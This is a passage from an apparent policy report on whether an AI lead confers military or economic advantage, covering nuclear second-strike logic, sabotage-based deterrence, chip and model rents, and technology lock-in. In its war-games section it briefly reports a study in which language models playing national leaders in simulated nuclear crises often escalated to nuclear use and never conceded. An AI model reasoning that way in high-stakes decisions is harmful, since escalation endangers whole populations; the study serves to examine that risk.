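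A government with a few months' lead could therefore break into many systems, and it might keep some hidden access after they were repaired. It is less certain that it could win anything with that access. Fearon warns that a cyber attacker who could disable an enemy's communications and sensors, and find every intrusion in its own systems, might gain a lot in a conventional war, at least briefly. But he also thinks that when both sides can hack each other, neither can be sure its own equipment will work, which might make them slower to attack.

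### War games

A war game could test the value of an AI lead if players fought the same war many times and organisers changed only the quality of one side's AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, used this method to study other factors in 2023. Its staff played a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times, changing assumptions such as whether American aircraft could use bases in Japan and whether a particular missile could hit ships. Taiwan stayed independent in most versions, though the United States and Japan lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft.

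An AI lead would be much harder to vary in such a game. The designers know roughly how many missiles each country has and how far they fly. For AI they would have to write a rule, such as that the leader's missiles hit 20% more often or that its commanders move twice for every enemy move, and their choice of rule would decide most of the result. A game could still show how large the effect of an AI lead would have to be to change the outcome.

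Researchers have also let AI models play the leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), leading language models took opposite sides in simulated nuclear crises. They often used nuclear weapons, and no model gave in, even when losing. Threats led the opponent to escalate more often than to comply.

These results are a warning against handing such decisions to AI, which nobody proposes doing for nuclear launches. The experiment studied how models reason, so it did not measure what a country gains from having a better model than its rival. The models also had nothing real to lose, and the paper cautions that a model that seems restrained in one setting may behave very differently in another. Researchers could use the same method to study unequal sides, and the paper suggests studying how different distributions of capability affect stability.

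### Whether AI could defeat a second strike

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They distinguish two kinds of military dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in many ways but could not escape nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could escape retaliation too, and could decide its rivals' fate. They compare the only country with superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

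The difference between the two is second-strike capability. A guest on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, explained that states have found it hard to impose their full wishes on nuclear-armed rivals for as long as nuclear deterrence has existed. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) examines whether AGI will remove that constraint.

Fearon argues that it will not. Before nuclear weapons, an attacker had to defeat a country's army to be able to destroy the country. A nuclear-armed country can destroy its enemy's cities even while losing on the battlefield. North Korea has 7% of the American population and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so a weaker country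 that cares more about the outcome can bid higher.

To escape this, a country would have to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in one attack or stop every one the enemy launched. The attack would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same time. Suppose the enemy has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. At 99.9% each, it rises to 90%, which still leaves a one in ten chance of losing at least a city. Fearon adds that nobody could rehearse such an attack, so not even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the odds.

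The defender can also make the attack harder. Fearon suggests more decoys, launchers that move at random, and submarines in large lakes that enemy submarine hunters cannot reach. He thinks a country that feared perfect missile defence would find other ways to deliver a bomb, including smuggling one into the enemy's territory in advance. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine showed how such smuggling could work by hitting Russian airfields with drones hidden in trucks deep inside Russia. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defences.

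Cyberattacks are the main alternative to bombing the launchers. Fearon argues that states can disconnect their nuclear systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they have so far, and Arbel and Tokson note that many Chinese systems are not on networks now. Disabling a command system would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

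Fearon treats a disarming attack and a perfect defence as separate problems, but a country could combine them. If it destroyed 95 of 100 single-warhead launchers and its defences stopped nine in ten of the remaining warheads, an average of half a warhead would get through. A reckless leader might accept that risk. But countermeasures such as smuggled bombs and decoys would make both figures guesses, and the country could not test them without fighting the war.

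Rendall and colleagues object that humans may be no better placed to judge what superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent than gorillas are to judge how humans might defeat them. They add that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely. Fearon answers that if people may attribute any power to AI, no policy makes sense, including racing, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. He accepts that his argument would fail if an AI could control the minds of generals, but thinks nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems in such a world.

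For AI as it exists in 2026, and for considerably better AI, Fearon has the stronger case. A lead of several months would leave the follower's submarines at sea and its warheads intact. China had only about 600 warheads in 2025, while the United States had several thousand, so an American lead in AI would give Beijing more reason to fear a disarming attack than a Chinese lead would give Washington.

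Nuclear weapons protect the country that has them much better than they protect its partners. Fearon thinks that if China were first to use AI to aim non-nuclear missiles faster and more accurately, it could disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. He expects the defender to have good responses, such as submarines and mobile launchers, if it has time to prepare them. Such an attack is the most plausible way that a lead in AI could change who controls territory. If it succeeded, Taiwan would lose its independence and the United States would lose a war, but China would not conquer the United States.

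### Whether the side falling behind would attack first

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns in his chapter of the Perry World House collection that a state might attack while it still had its second-strike capability, because it thought a rival would soon have AI that could cancel its nuclear deterrent. The Soviet Union and the United States had many years to build hotlines and agree on rules, but AI could change the military balance in weeks or months.

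The reasoning of a country that is falling behind can be written as a simple comparison. Attacking makes sense to its leaders if

p × s × L > C

where p is the chance that the rival will otherwise gain lasting domination, s is the chance that the attack would prevent it, L is how bad domination would be, and C is the expected cost of attacking. Suppose L is 100, the attack has a 20% chance of causing a nuclear war that is equally bad, so that C is 20, and s is a half. The leaders would attack if they put p above 40%. If they thought domination ten times worse than nuclear war, they would attack at 4%. If the rival had spread its data centres and knowledge so widely that s was only 10%, then at the original value of L they would never attack.

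Politicians who describe losing as the end of everything raise L and p for their own side and perhaps for the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that war is especially likely if the leading side can't credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose turning this danger into a form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If any state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if those failed, with attacks on data centres. Every state would expect this, so none would try. The three reason that a threatened state may prefer sabotage to a future in which its survival is always at risk.

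Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project is a less reliable deterrent than nuclear weapons. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but there is no agreement on what would count as a bid for sole control. A rival would have to notice the bid inside a private company's data centre, and Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft. Nuclear retaliation also comes after an attack, while sabotage has to come before the harm, on evidence that might be wrong. Rendall and colleagues report disagreement about whether cyberattacks could stop a project. If cyberattacks could not, the threat would depend on bombing a nuclear power's territory.

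The history is somewhat reassuring. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet programme during the four years of its nuclear monopoly, although the Soviet Union could not have retaliated in kind. Gordin notes that the Soviets kept quiet about their first successful test partly because they feared such an attack.

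Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over research that looks harmless, and they expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, at least for now. But they point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war over weapons that it feared would change the balance of power. The risk of war would be highest if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) advises the American government to prepare for a nuclear-armed adversary that threatens to strike such a project.

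A country falling behind could also attack something other than its rival's AI. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that American technology controls could drive China to look for leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, including those American companies use to train their models. China could slow the American effort by blockading the island, without firing on the United States, but Washington would then have to decide whether to fight.

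## Economic rents: evidence from company accounts, prices and trade

Taiwan dominates the production of advanced chips, which would give China leverage in a blockade and also lets the island's leading chipmaker charge high prices in peacetime. A country that led in AI might likewise charge high prices for its models and tools, and earn economic rents from other countries.

### Who earns a rent and who pays it

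Suppose an AI service costs its maker $1 to supply, including an ordinary return for investors, and saves the customer $10. If several companies offer the same service, competition pushes the price towards $1 and the customer keeps about $9. A sole supplier might charge $7, which would give it a rent of $6 and leave the customer $3 better off.

The effect on a country depends on where the two companies are. If both are American, the $6 only moves between them. If the customer is German, the $6 goes from Germany to the United States, where the government can tax it. Germany still gains $3, and would gain about $9 if suppliers competed. Warnings about the economic cost of losing usually combine the rent with the gain from use. But a country loses the gain from use only if its companies don't adopt the technology or can't get it.

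A government that restricts exports to protect its lead also gives up some of the rent. In November 2026, Nvidia's sales forecast for the next quarter included no data-centre computing chips for China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). This is partly because of American controls and partly because Beijing wants to use Chinese chips. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made a similar point about models, quoted in Willison (2026). He wrote that nobody would build $100 billion data centres to serve only the hundred or so companies that the government allowed.

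### What innovators usually keep

The leading-sector theory assumes that the country behind the breakthroughs collects large profits from them. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that American companies had kept about 2.2% of the value of new technology since the Second World War. Nearly all the rest went to customers, because prices fall when a company can't keep the benefit of a better method as profit.

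The share was small because innovators kept about 7% of the gain at first, and their extra profit then fell by about a fifth each year as patents expired and competitors copied or improved on the product. An innovation worth $100 a year to society would earn its maker $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 in the eleventh, while society would still gain $100 a year.

Nordhaus applied these estimates to the internet boom. Between 1995 and 2000, investors added about $6 trillion to the value of computer, software and telecommunications companies. By his calculation, that increase was justified only if the companies would keep around 90% of the value they created. At the historical rates, it should have been about $400 billion.

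Nordhaus's figure is an average over very different industries. Drug companies with strong patents keep a large part of what their products are worth, while improvements in weather forecasting earn forecasters almost nothing. AI companies could be more like drug companies. He also measured profits, so he would have missed any rents that companies paid out as high salaries, and those rents may be large in AI.

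Companies that reach a market first often do badly too. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) challenged earlier studies in which pioneers held about 30% of their markets on average. Those studies covered only companies that had survived, and they relied on companies to describe themselves. In one database, 52% called themselves pioneers. Golder and Tellis used articles and books, many written as each market was emerging, to identify the company that sold the first product. They had full records for 36 product categories. They also tracked each category's "early leader", the company with the largest share when sales began to grow quickly. Early leaders entered the market 13 years after the pioneer on average.

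| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still the leader around 1990 | 11% | More than half |

In markets that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led for only five years. MITS sold the first personal computer in 1975, but IBM, which entered in 1981, was the leader when Golder and Tellis did their research. Leadership sometimes moved to another country. American companies were the first to sell fax machines and video games, but the Japanese companies Sharp and Nintendo later led those markets.

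The comparison is biased towards early leaders, because companies are only called that once they have succeeded. It is still useful for thinking about AI, since American companies are both pioneers and early leaders. OpenAI was a pioneer with its first reasoning model, and DeepSeek followed in four months. But ChatGPT is also an early leader, with more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, and early leaders tended to last.

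A pioneer's advantage also depends on the kind of product. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, a later study of 36 product categories, found that pioneers did worse where latecomers could build on much newer technology and where customers cared more about quality than variety. AI models fit both conditions well.

### Leads that lasted in the chip industry

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. In 2024 it earned net income of €7.6 billion on sales of €28.3 billion. Much of the early research took place elsewhere, in Japan and in American national laboratories, with money from Intel and other American chipmakers. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon were among the leading makers of earlier lithography machines. ASML spent about two decades turning the research into a machine that worked reliably in a factory, relying on suppliers such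 as Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors.

Arbel and Tokson credit such leads to capital and know-how, but the small size of the market probably helps too. ASML sold 44 of these machines in 2024, nearly all to a handful of chipmakers. A competitor would have to spend billions before its first sale, persuade a customer to risk a factory on an unproven machine, and then share a few dozen orders a year with ASML.

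TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, has a similar position. The economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, cite an estimate that AI chips took 9% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines in 2025 and would take 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. They think TSMC and Nvidia could charge even more, but ration supply instead to keep the market growing.

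Most industries that need this much capital earn much less. Narayanan and Kapur compared railways, electricity, telecommunications, airlines, cloud computing and chip manufacturing in *Up the Stack*. Airlines typically keep 2% to 4% of their revenue as profit. The companies that laid fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s built so much capacity that prices collapsed, and about $2 trillion of stock market value disappeared. Only cloud computing and chip manufacturing avoided low profits. Cloud companies made it expensive for customers to leave, and TSMC became almost the only supplier of the most advanced chips. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar thinks regulation was the main reason railway, electricity and telecommunications companies earned so little. If he is right, lightly regulated AI companies might do better than the comparison suggests.

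Leads in chips can also end. Japan's lead in memory chips passed to South Korea's Samsung in the early 1990s. Intel made the world's most advanced processors for decades before TSMC overtook it in the late 2010s.

### Nvidia's and Anthropic's accounts in 2026

Nvidia and Anthropic published results for the third quarter of their financial years in November 2026. The table uses Nvidia's own figures. Anthropic's figures come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

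| | Nvidia | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $115.8 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating result | Profit of $77.5 billion | Loss of $567 million |
| Net result | Profit of $65.3 billion | Loss of $23.3 billion, mostly an accounting charge |

Nvidia's profits are the clearest evidence of a large rent anywhere in AI. Its customers paid it about three dollars for every dollar it spent on making, developing and selling its products. However, some of that profit is a reward for years of earlier research and for risk, and some comes from a shortage that may pass. The company expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the following quarter.

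Anthropic's loss is harder to interpret. The company may earn a good profit on each answer that Claude gives and spend it on building the next model. According to Garicano and Saa-Requejo, the cost of training a frontier model has risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and a company that kept its profits instead of reinvesting them would soon fall behind. They compare the AI labs to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI reinvested its scanner revenue to stay ahead, but needed a rescue by 1980.

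Anthropic has also promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Much of the money that customers pay for AI models therefore ends up with the owners of data centres and the makers of chips. In 2026, a country missed out on very little profit from selling models if it had no frontier AI company, but on a great deal of profit if it had no company like Nvidia, TSMC or ASML. However, the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands had won those positions before the current race began.

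### Falling prices and easy switching

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word on average. In early 2023, matching the original GPT-4's performance on advanced science questions cost $30 per million input tokens. Three years later, open-weight models did so for less than 10 cents, according to Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar*. Prices at the frontier have fallen too. OpenAI's o3 cost $10 per million input tokens at its release in April 2025, and GPT-5, a better model, cost $1.25 that August.

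The cost of running a model of given ability has fallen along with prices, so falling prices alone don't show that rents are small. How long a company can charge a premium for a new model is better evidence. Ball wrote that companies earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. If open-weight models are usually four to nine months behind, the best American models have a market to themselves for roughly that long.

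Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that open-weight models limit what the leading companies can charge. When they wrote, the most used Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. But the limit is evidently far above the Chinese model's price, because many customers will pay much more for a model that is somewhat better or that they trust more. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times what it had been a year earlier, although a Chinese model was available at about a twentieth of the price.

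Customers also switch easily. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the most popular model on Cursor, a tool for writing software, changed almost every month in 2025. In April 2026, four of the six most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, were Chinese. Developers choose OpenRouter partly because they want to switch, so they are a poor guide to banks and hospitals, which sign long contracts and must check each new supplier.

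### The argument over natural monopoly

A natural monopoly exists when one company can supply a whole market more cheaply than two or more could. If C(Q) is the cost of supplying a quantity Q, and Q₁ and Q₂ are any two parts that add up to Q, the condition is

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Railways were often natural monopolies, because laying a second line beside the first doubled the largest cost. Some legal scholars think AI is one too, since training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap. *Neural Network Effects*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, urges governments to act before one company takes the whole market for AI models.

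Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that a fixed cost creates a monopoly only if it is large compared with the market. They put the cost of training a model like GPT-5 at about $1 billion and the yearly cost of running it for users at about $5 billion, against more than $10 billion in revenue. A market of that size has room for several companies, but by the same reasoning ASML's does not.

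Goldstein and Salib also argue that it is cheap to follow the leader in AI. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, and in late 2024 DeepSeek trained V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. Critics point out that the $5 million leaves out DeepSeek's research costs. They answer that OpenAI had such costs too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's method without paying for the research again.

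Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a model of given ability halves every eight months, or falls to about 35% in a year. If the cost of a frontier model also rises 2.4-fold a year, a company that wants to match a year-old frontier model today pays 0.35 ÷ 2.4 of the leader's current cost, or about a seventh. The follower can do this only if it can learn the leader's methods, which is the same copying that limits a lead in capability.

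Their last main argument is that AI companies now gain little from using customers' conversations to improve their models and attract more customers. This effect would resemble the way social networks become more valuable as more people join. Goldstein and Salib think it is weak because companies improve their models mainly by having them practise on problems in virtual environments, which engineers can build without any users.

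Narayanan and Kapur make the best case against them while accepting nearly all of this. They agree that models are becoming interchangeable and that competition will push prices towards cost, and for that reason they expect AI companies to sell products that are hard to leave. An AI agent that works with every team in a company would learn how the company runs, and nobody could transfer that knowledge to a competitor's agent unless the maker allowed it. They call this "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired". Its maker could charge a rent even if ten other companies had equally good models.

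OpenAI already earns most of its revenue from ChatGPT, not from selling access to its models. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* adds that other companies' apps could draw more customers to the most popular model. But Microsoft and other established software companies hold customers' records and have contracts with them, so they might collect the rents from AI products instead.

Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips, cloud computing and lithography out of their analysis. Those parts of the industry have the highest profits, so even if Goldstein and Salib are right, their conclusion doesn't apply to most of the rent that exists in 2026. They do mention one threat to that rent, which is that Google now makes its own AI chips.

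### One country's yearly bill

A rough calculation can estimate these payments for a country that buys its AI from abroad. The example country has output of $5 trillion a year, about the size of Germany's economy and about 4% of the world's. At their third-quarter rates, Nvidia would collect $463 billion in a year and Anthropic $68 billion. The calculation assumes that all the companies selling AI models and tools together collect five times as much as Anthropic, which is a guess, and that the country buys 4% of what they and Nvidia sell.

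It would then pay Nvidia about $18.5 billion and the model companies about $13.6 billion. Adding the two overstates the total, because the model companies pass some of their revenue to Nvidia. Nvidia keeps 56% of its revenue as net income and the model companies roughly break even, so about $10 billion of the total is profit, most of it rent.

| | A year | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to foreign chip and model companies | $32 billion | 0.6% |
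| Part of those payments that is rent, at most | $10 billion | 0.2% |
| Gain if AI saves a tenth of the time on a quarter of all work | $75 billion | 1.5% |
| Gain on a pessimistic estimate | $33 billion | 0.7% |

The third row assumes that pay makes up 60% of output. The last row uses the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which he made before AI agents could do a day's work by themselves. On that estimate, the country barely covers its bill, but this is a harsh test because much of the chip spending in 2026 is for services that companies will use later.

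The rent could grow much larger if companies use foreign AI to replace staff. Suppose foreign AI agents do a tenth of the country's work, for which people used to earn wages worth 6% of national output. If competition holds the price to a tenth of those wages, the country pays 0.6% of its output abroad and keeps the other 5.4%, provided the replaced workers find equally productive jobs. If one supplier can charge 90% of the old wages, the country pays 5.4% abroad and keeps only 0.6%. That payment would be more than twice what most governments spend on defence, and the treasury would also lose the tax on those wages.

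The size of the loss therefore depends mostly on whether suppliers compete. A third country would be better off with American and Chinese companies competing for the same customers than with a clear victory by either side. China has its own AI companies and open-weight models, so rents on models are a small worry for it, and its dependence on foreign chips is a larger one.

### Europe after the internet

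Europe's experience with the internet is the closest real case of a rich region losing a digital technology. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web in 1989 at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, but American companies came to dominate search, social networks and cloud computing. In a 2024 report for the European Commission, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, wrote that output per hour in the European Union had fallen from 95% of the American level in 1995 to below 80%. He attributed the decline mainly to digital technology. He found that, excluding the technology sector, productivity had grown about as fast in Europe as in America over the previous twenty years.

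The lost profits were much smaller. In 2024 Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $102 billion in revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and Meta earned about $38 billion in Europe. If both made their usual operating margins there, their profit was about $49 billion, or 0.2% of the combined output of the European Union and Britain. Apple, Amazon and Microsoft would add to this, though some of their profit would have been an ordinary return on investment.

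A 25% tax on that $49 billion would have raised about $12 billion, or 0.05% of output. European governments collected some tax on these profits, but unevenly, because many American companies book their European profits in Ireland. In 2018 the European Commission proposed a 3% tax on the revenue of large digital companies, which it expected to raise about €5 billion a year. The member states could not agree on it, so several adopted their own versions. Such taxes can also be hard to keep. Canada dropped its digital tax in June 2025 after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it.

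Economists dispute how much of Europe's productivity gap with America comes from losing the internet race, partly because the gap is hard to measure. Growth statistics count a faster computer at the same price as extra output, which raises measured growth more in America because it makes far more of these products. But Europeans also benefit when computing gets cheaper. Measured by what people could buy with their incomes in each year, output per head in the European Union was about 70% of the American level in 2023, no lower than in 2000, partly because poorer members in eastern Europe were catching up.

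Economists also disagree about whether Europe lost by failing to own the new industry or by using its products badly. In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen compared companies operating in Britain. They found that American-owned companies got more output from their computers than other foreign-owned ones, and attributed this to how American companies hire, reward and promote their staff. Having a European Google would not have changed how other European companies manage their staff. Draghi's critics can also point to weak investment after the euro crisis, and to national rules that make it hard for a company to grow across the continent.

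Even if digital technology caused only a third of the fall that Draghi describes, it would have cost Europe about 5% of output, around 25 times the profit that Google and Meta made there. Garicano and Saa-Requejo similarly expect companies that reorganise their work around AI to keep most of its value, and they advise Europe to concentrate on that reorganisation. They also want a group of middle-sized powers to pay for a shared open-weight model, one or two steps behind the frontier, as a safeguard against high prices or rationed access.

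One reader objected that Europe has no reason to spend money making another model if models are going to be cheap. Another, who had helped write an earlier proposal for a European AI laboratory, doubted any plan that relied on open models, because Chinese ones seemed to be falling further behind. The first objection holds as long as Chinese companies keep giving their models away. If they stopped, Europe would have few substitutes to help it resist an American company's prices.

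## Standards and dependence: cases of lock-in and of being cut off

An American AI company could charge European customers high prices only while those customers found it hard to leave. The American AI Action Plan's prediction that the largest ecosystem will set global standards also depends on customers staying with what they chose first. Economists have a simple model of when customers stay.

### Arthur's model

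In a 1989 article in the *Economic Journal*, W. Brian Arthur studied increasing returns to adoption, where a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. For example, people write more programs for a popular computer system, and more people learn to run it.

Suppose two systems, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the buyers value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier sale of a system adds 0.1 to its value for later buyers. At first everyone buys the system they prefer, and the lead moves back and forth by chance. But once A is more than 20 sales ahead, the value added by its extra sales exceeds the difference of 2 in taste, so every later buyer chooses A, even those who prefer B. On average, one system gets this far ahead after 441 sales, and which one depends only on the order in which buyers arrived.

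A worse technology can win in this way. In one of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 1 with every ten sales, while technology B starts at 4 and gains 3 with every ten sales. Every buyer picks A. After 100 sales A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 if the same people had bought it.

Governments that expect lock-in therefore have a reason to subsidise early sales. If the first 21 sales of A were discounted by slightly more than 2, both kinds of buyer would choose A, and it would need no discount afterwards.

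Lock-in can still end, because real systems improve through research as well as by gaining users, which is the only way they improve in Arthur's model. If A were 100 sales ahead, a new version of B worth 13 more would win over even the buyers who prefer A. Lock-in never starts if other people's purchases add nothing to a system's value.

### The typewriter keyboard

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described in a 1985 article. Typewriter makers settled on the layout in the 1870s, partly to stop the metal type bars from jamming. Typists learned it because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew them. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, but hardly anyone switched, even though US Navy tests in the 1940s suggested that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten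 days.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy's tests were badly designed and that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. In a 1956 study for the American government, typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days to regain their old speed. After that, they improved less than typists who got the same extra practice on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if a better layout offered large gains, some company would have made money by persuading customers to switch.

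Their rebuttal weakens the claim that markets get stuck with bad technology. But a country can lose by adopting even a good standard if, unlike QWERTY, it belongs to a foreign company that can collect royalties on it. How much the country loses depends on who controls the standard and what they can charge for it.

### GSM, WAPI, TD-SCDMA and 5G

Europe won the contest over digital mobile phones. In 1987 operators from 13 European countries agreed to adopt one standard, GSM, and the first network opened in Finland in 1991. American operators used several competing standards. By the mid-2000s GSM and its successors served about four fifths of the world's mobile users, and in 2008 Finland's Nokia sold nearly 40% of all mobile phones.

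Nokia's lead lasted less than two decades. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, competition moved to operating systems and apps, and Nokia sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014. Europe kept a strong position in network equipment through Nokia and Sweden's Ericsson, but the largest royalties went to Qualcomm, an American company whose patents covered much of the next generation of networks, including the European version. In 2024 Qualcomm earned about $5.6 billion from licensing, more than the patent businesses of Ericsson and Nokia combined.

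China had much less success when it tried to impose its own standards. In 2003 it announced that all wireless networking equipment sold in the country would have to use WAPI, a Chinese security standard, and that foreign companies would have to get the technology from selected Chinese firms. Intel said it would stop shipping its wireless chips to China, the American government protested, and Beijing suspended the requirement in April 2004. The International Organization for Standardization rejected WAPI two years later.

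TD-SCDMA, a Chinese standard for third-generation (3G) phones, won international recognition in 2000. The government then delayed 3G licences until 2009, more than seven years after Japan's first service, partly to give the standard time to mature. It assigned TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, the largest operator. At the end of 2012, China Mobile had nearly two thirds of the country's mobile customers but less than 40% of those using 3G. Almost no foreign operator had adopted the standard by then. Chinese engineers still gained experience that helped them with the next generation.

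Huawei had much more influence over 5G. In 2016 the industry's standards group adopted Huawei's preferred error-correcting method for one part of the system and the one preferred by Qualcomm and others for another. Huawei now owns one of the largest collections of 5G patents, but it earned only about $560 million from licensing in 2022, roughly 0.6% of its total revenue. Its place in the standard didn't protect it when the United States stopped chipmakers from supplying it in 2020. Its revenue then fell by 29% in a year, far more than it earns from licensing, though part of the fall came from selling its cheaper phone brand.

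### Which parts of AI are hard to leave

An AI system has many parts, and customers can replace some of them much more easily than others.

| Part | What keeps customers | How hard it is to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and their software | Programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's software | Hard. Epoch AI considers CANN, Huawei's equivalent, far less mature |
| Cloud services | Stored data, long contracts and staff who know one provider | Fairly hard, though European law bans switching charges from 2027 |
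| Agents | What they have learned about a company | Possibly hard, but there is little experience so far |
| Models | Instructions and tests written for one model | Usually easy |
| Interfaces | Other software that expects the same format | Easy, because competitors copy one another's formats |

Lock-in is therefore strongest in chips, where the American lead is also largest. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 does nearly seven times as much arithmetic as the Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip of 2026, at about twice the price. Nvidia also has better software, so a customer would have little reason to switch to Huawei even if switching were free.

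Popular interfaces don't necessarily bring in money. Nobody charges for QWERTY or for the Model Context Protocol, a way of connecting models to other software that Anthropic published in 2024. OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol within months, and Anthropic gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation, in December 2025.

Formal standards bodies also matter less than talk of setting global standards suggests. The main international committee on AI standards, which began work in 2017, has an American secretariat. Its best-known standard, which describes how an organisation should manage AI, is voluntary and doesn't favour either country's models.

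A country that loses the race in AI models can still write safety rules that the winner has to obey, because that power depends more on the size of its market than on who has the best technology. The European Union has no company at the frontier except perhaps France's Mistral, yet its AI Act applies to any foreign company that sells AI there. Many companies extended the EU's 2018 data protection rules to customers elsewhere because one set of rules was simpler to follow.

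### Selling whole systems abroad

The Trump administration wants to turn America's lead in AI into lasting foreign dependence on American technology. On 23 July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a programme for exporting complete American AI systems. Groups of companies would offer foreign buyers chips, cloud services, models, security and applications together, and the government would help with loans and guarantees. This help resembles the early discount in Arthur's model, and makes sense only if customers would find it hard to leave later. They would probably find it harder to leave a package that included chips than an AI model alone.

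A related American alliance, Pax Silica, covers the supply of chips and advanced manufacturing. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Israel and Britain, and India joined in February 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

China's exports are harder to assess, because announcements often run ahead of construction. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister said that the country would install 3,000 Huawei AI chips, but the government withdrew the statement within days. Alibaba, by contrast, already ran cloud data centres in several Asian countries when it announced its first ones in Brazil, France and the Netherlands in September 2025. But on 19 November 2026, after Washington tightened its chip rules, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the company might scale back its long-term expansion target (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026,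 *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over*).

Huawei's ability to supply the world is limited too. Even the Chinese company DeepSeek has to wait more than a year for the latest Chinese chips, according to Kok and colleagues, and every chip Huawei sends abroad is one a Chinese customer can't have. The spread of cheap Chinese data centres through poorer countries, which Anthropic warns about, therefore depends on China getting plenty of foreign chips for use at home. If the controls hold, that harm is unlikely before the end of the decade.

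Ding also objects to the idea that countries must choose between two self-contained rival systems, pointing out that real AI systems mix American and Chinese parts. A data centre in Malaysia may run Nvidia chips for ByteDance, and an American company may run a Chinese model on servers in the United States. Even Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, according to a teardown that Epoch AI cites. Counting such systems as wins for one country hides which part a foreign government could withhold, which is more useful to know.

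### Chinese models inside American companies

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees argued that America itself was becoming dependent. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares Chinese open-weight models to Huawei's network equipment. An intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

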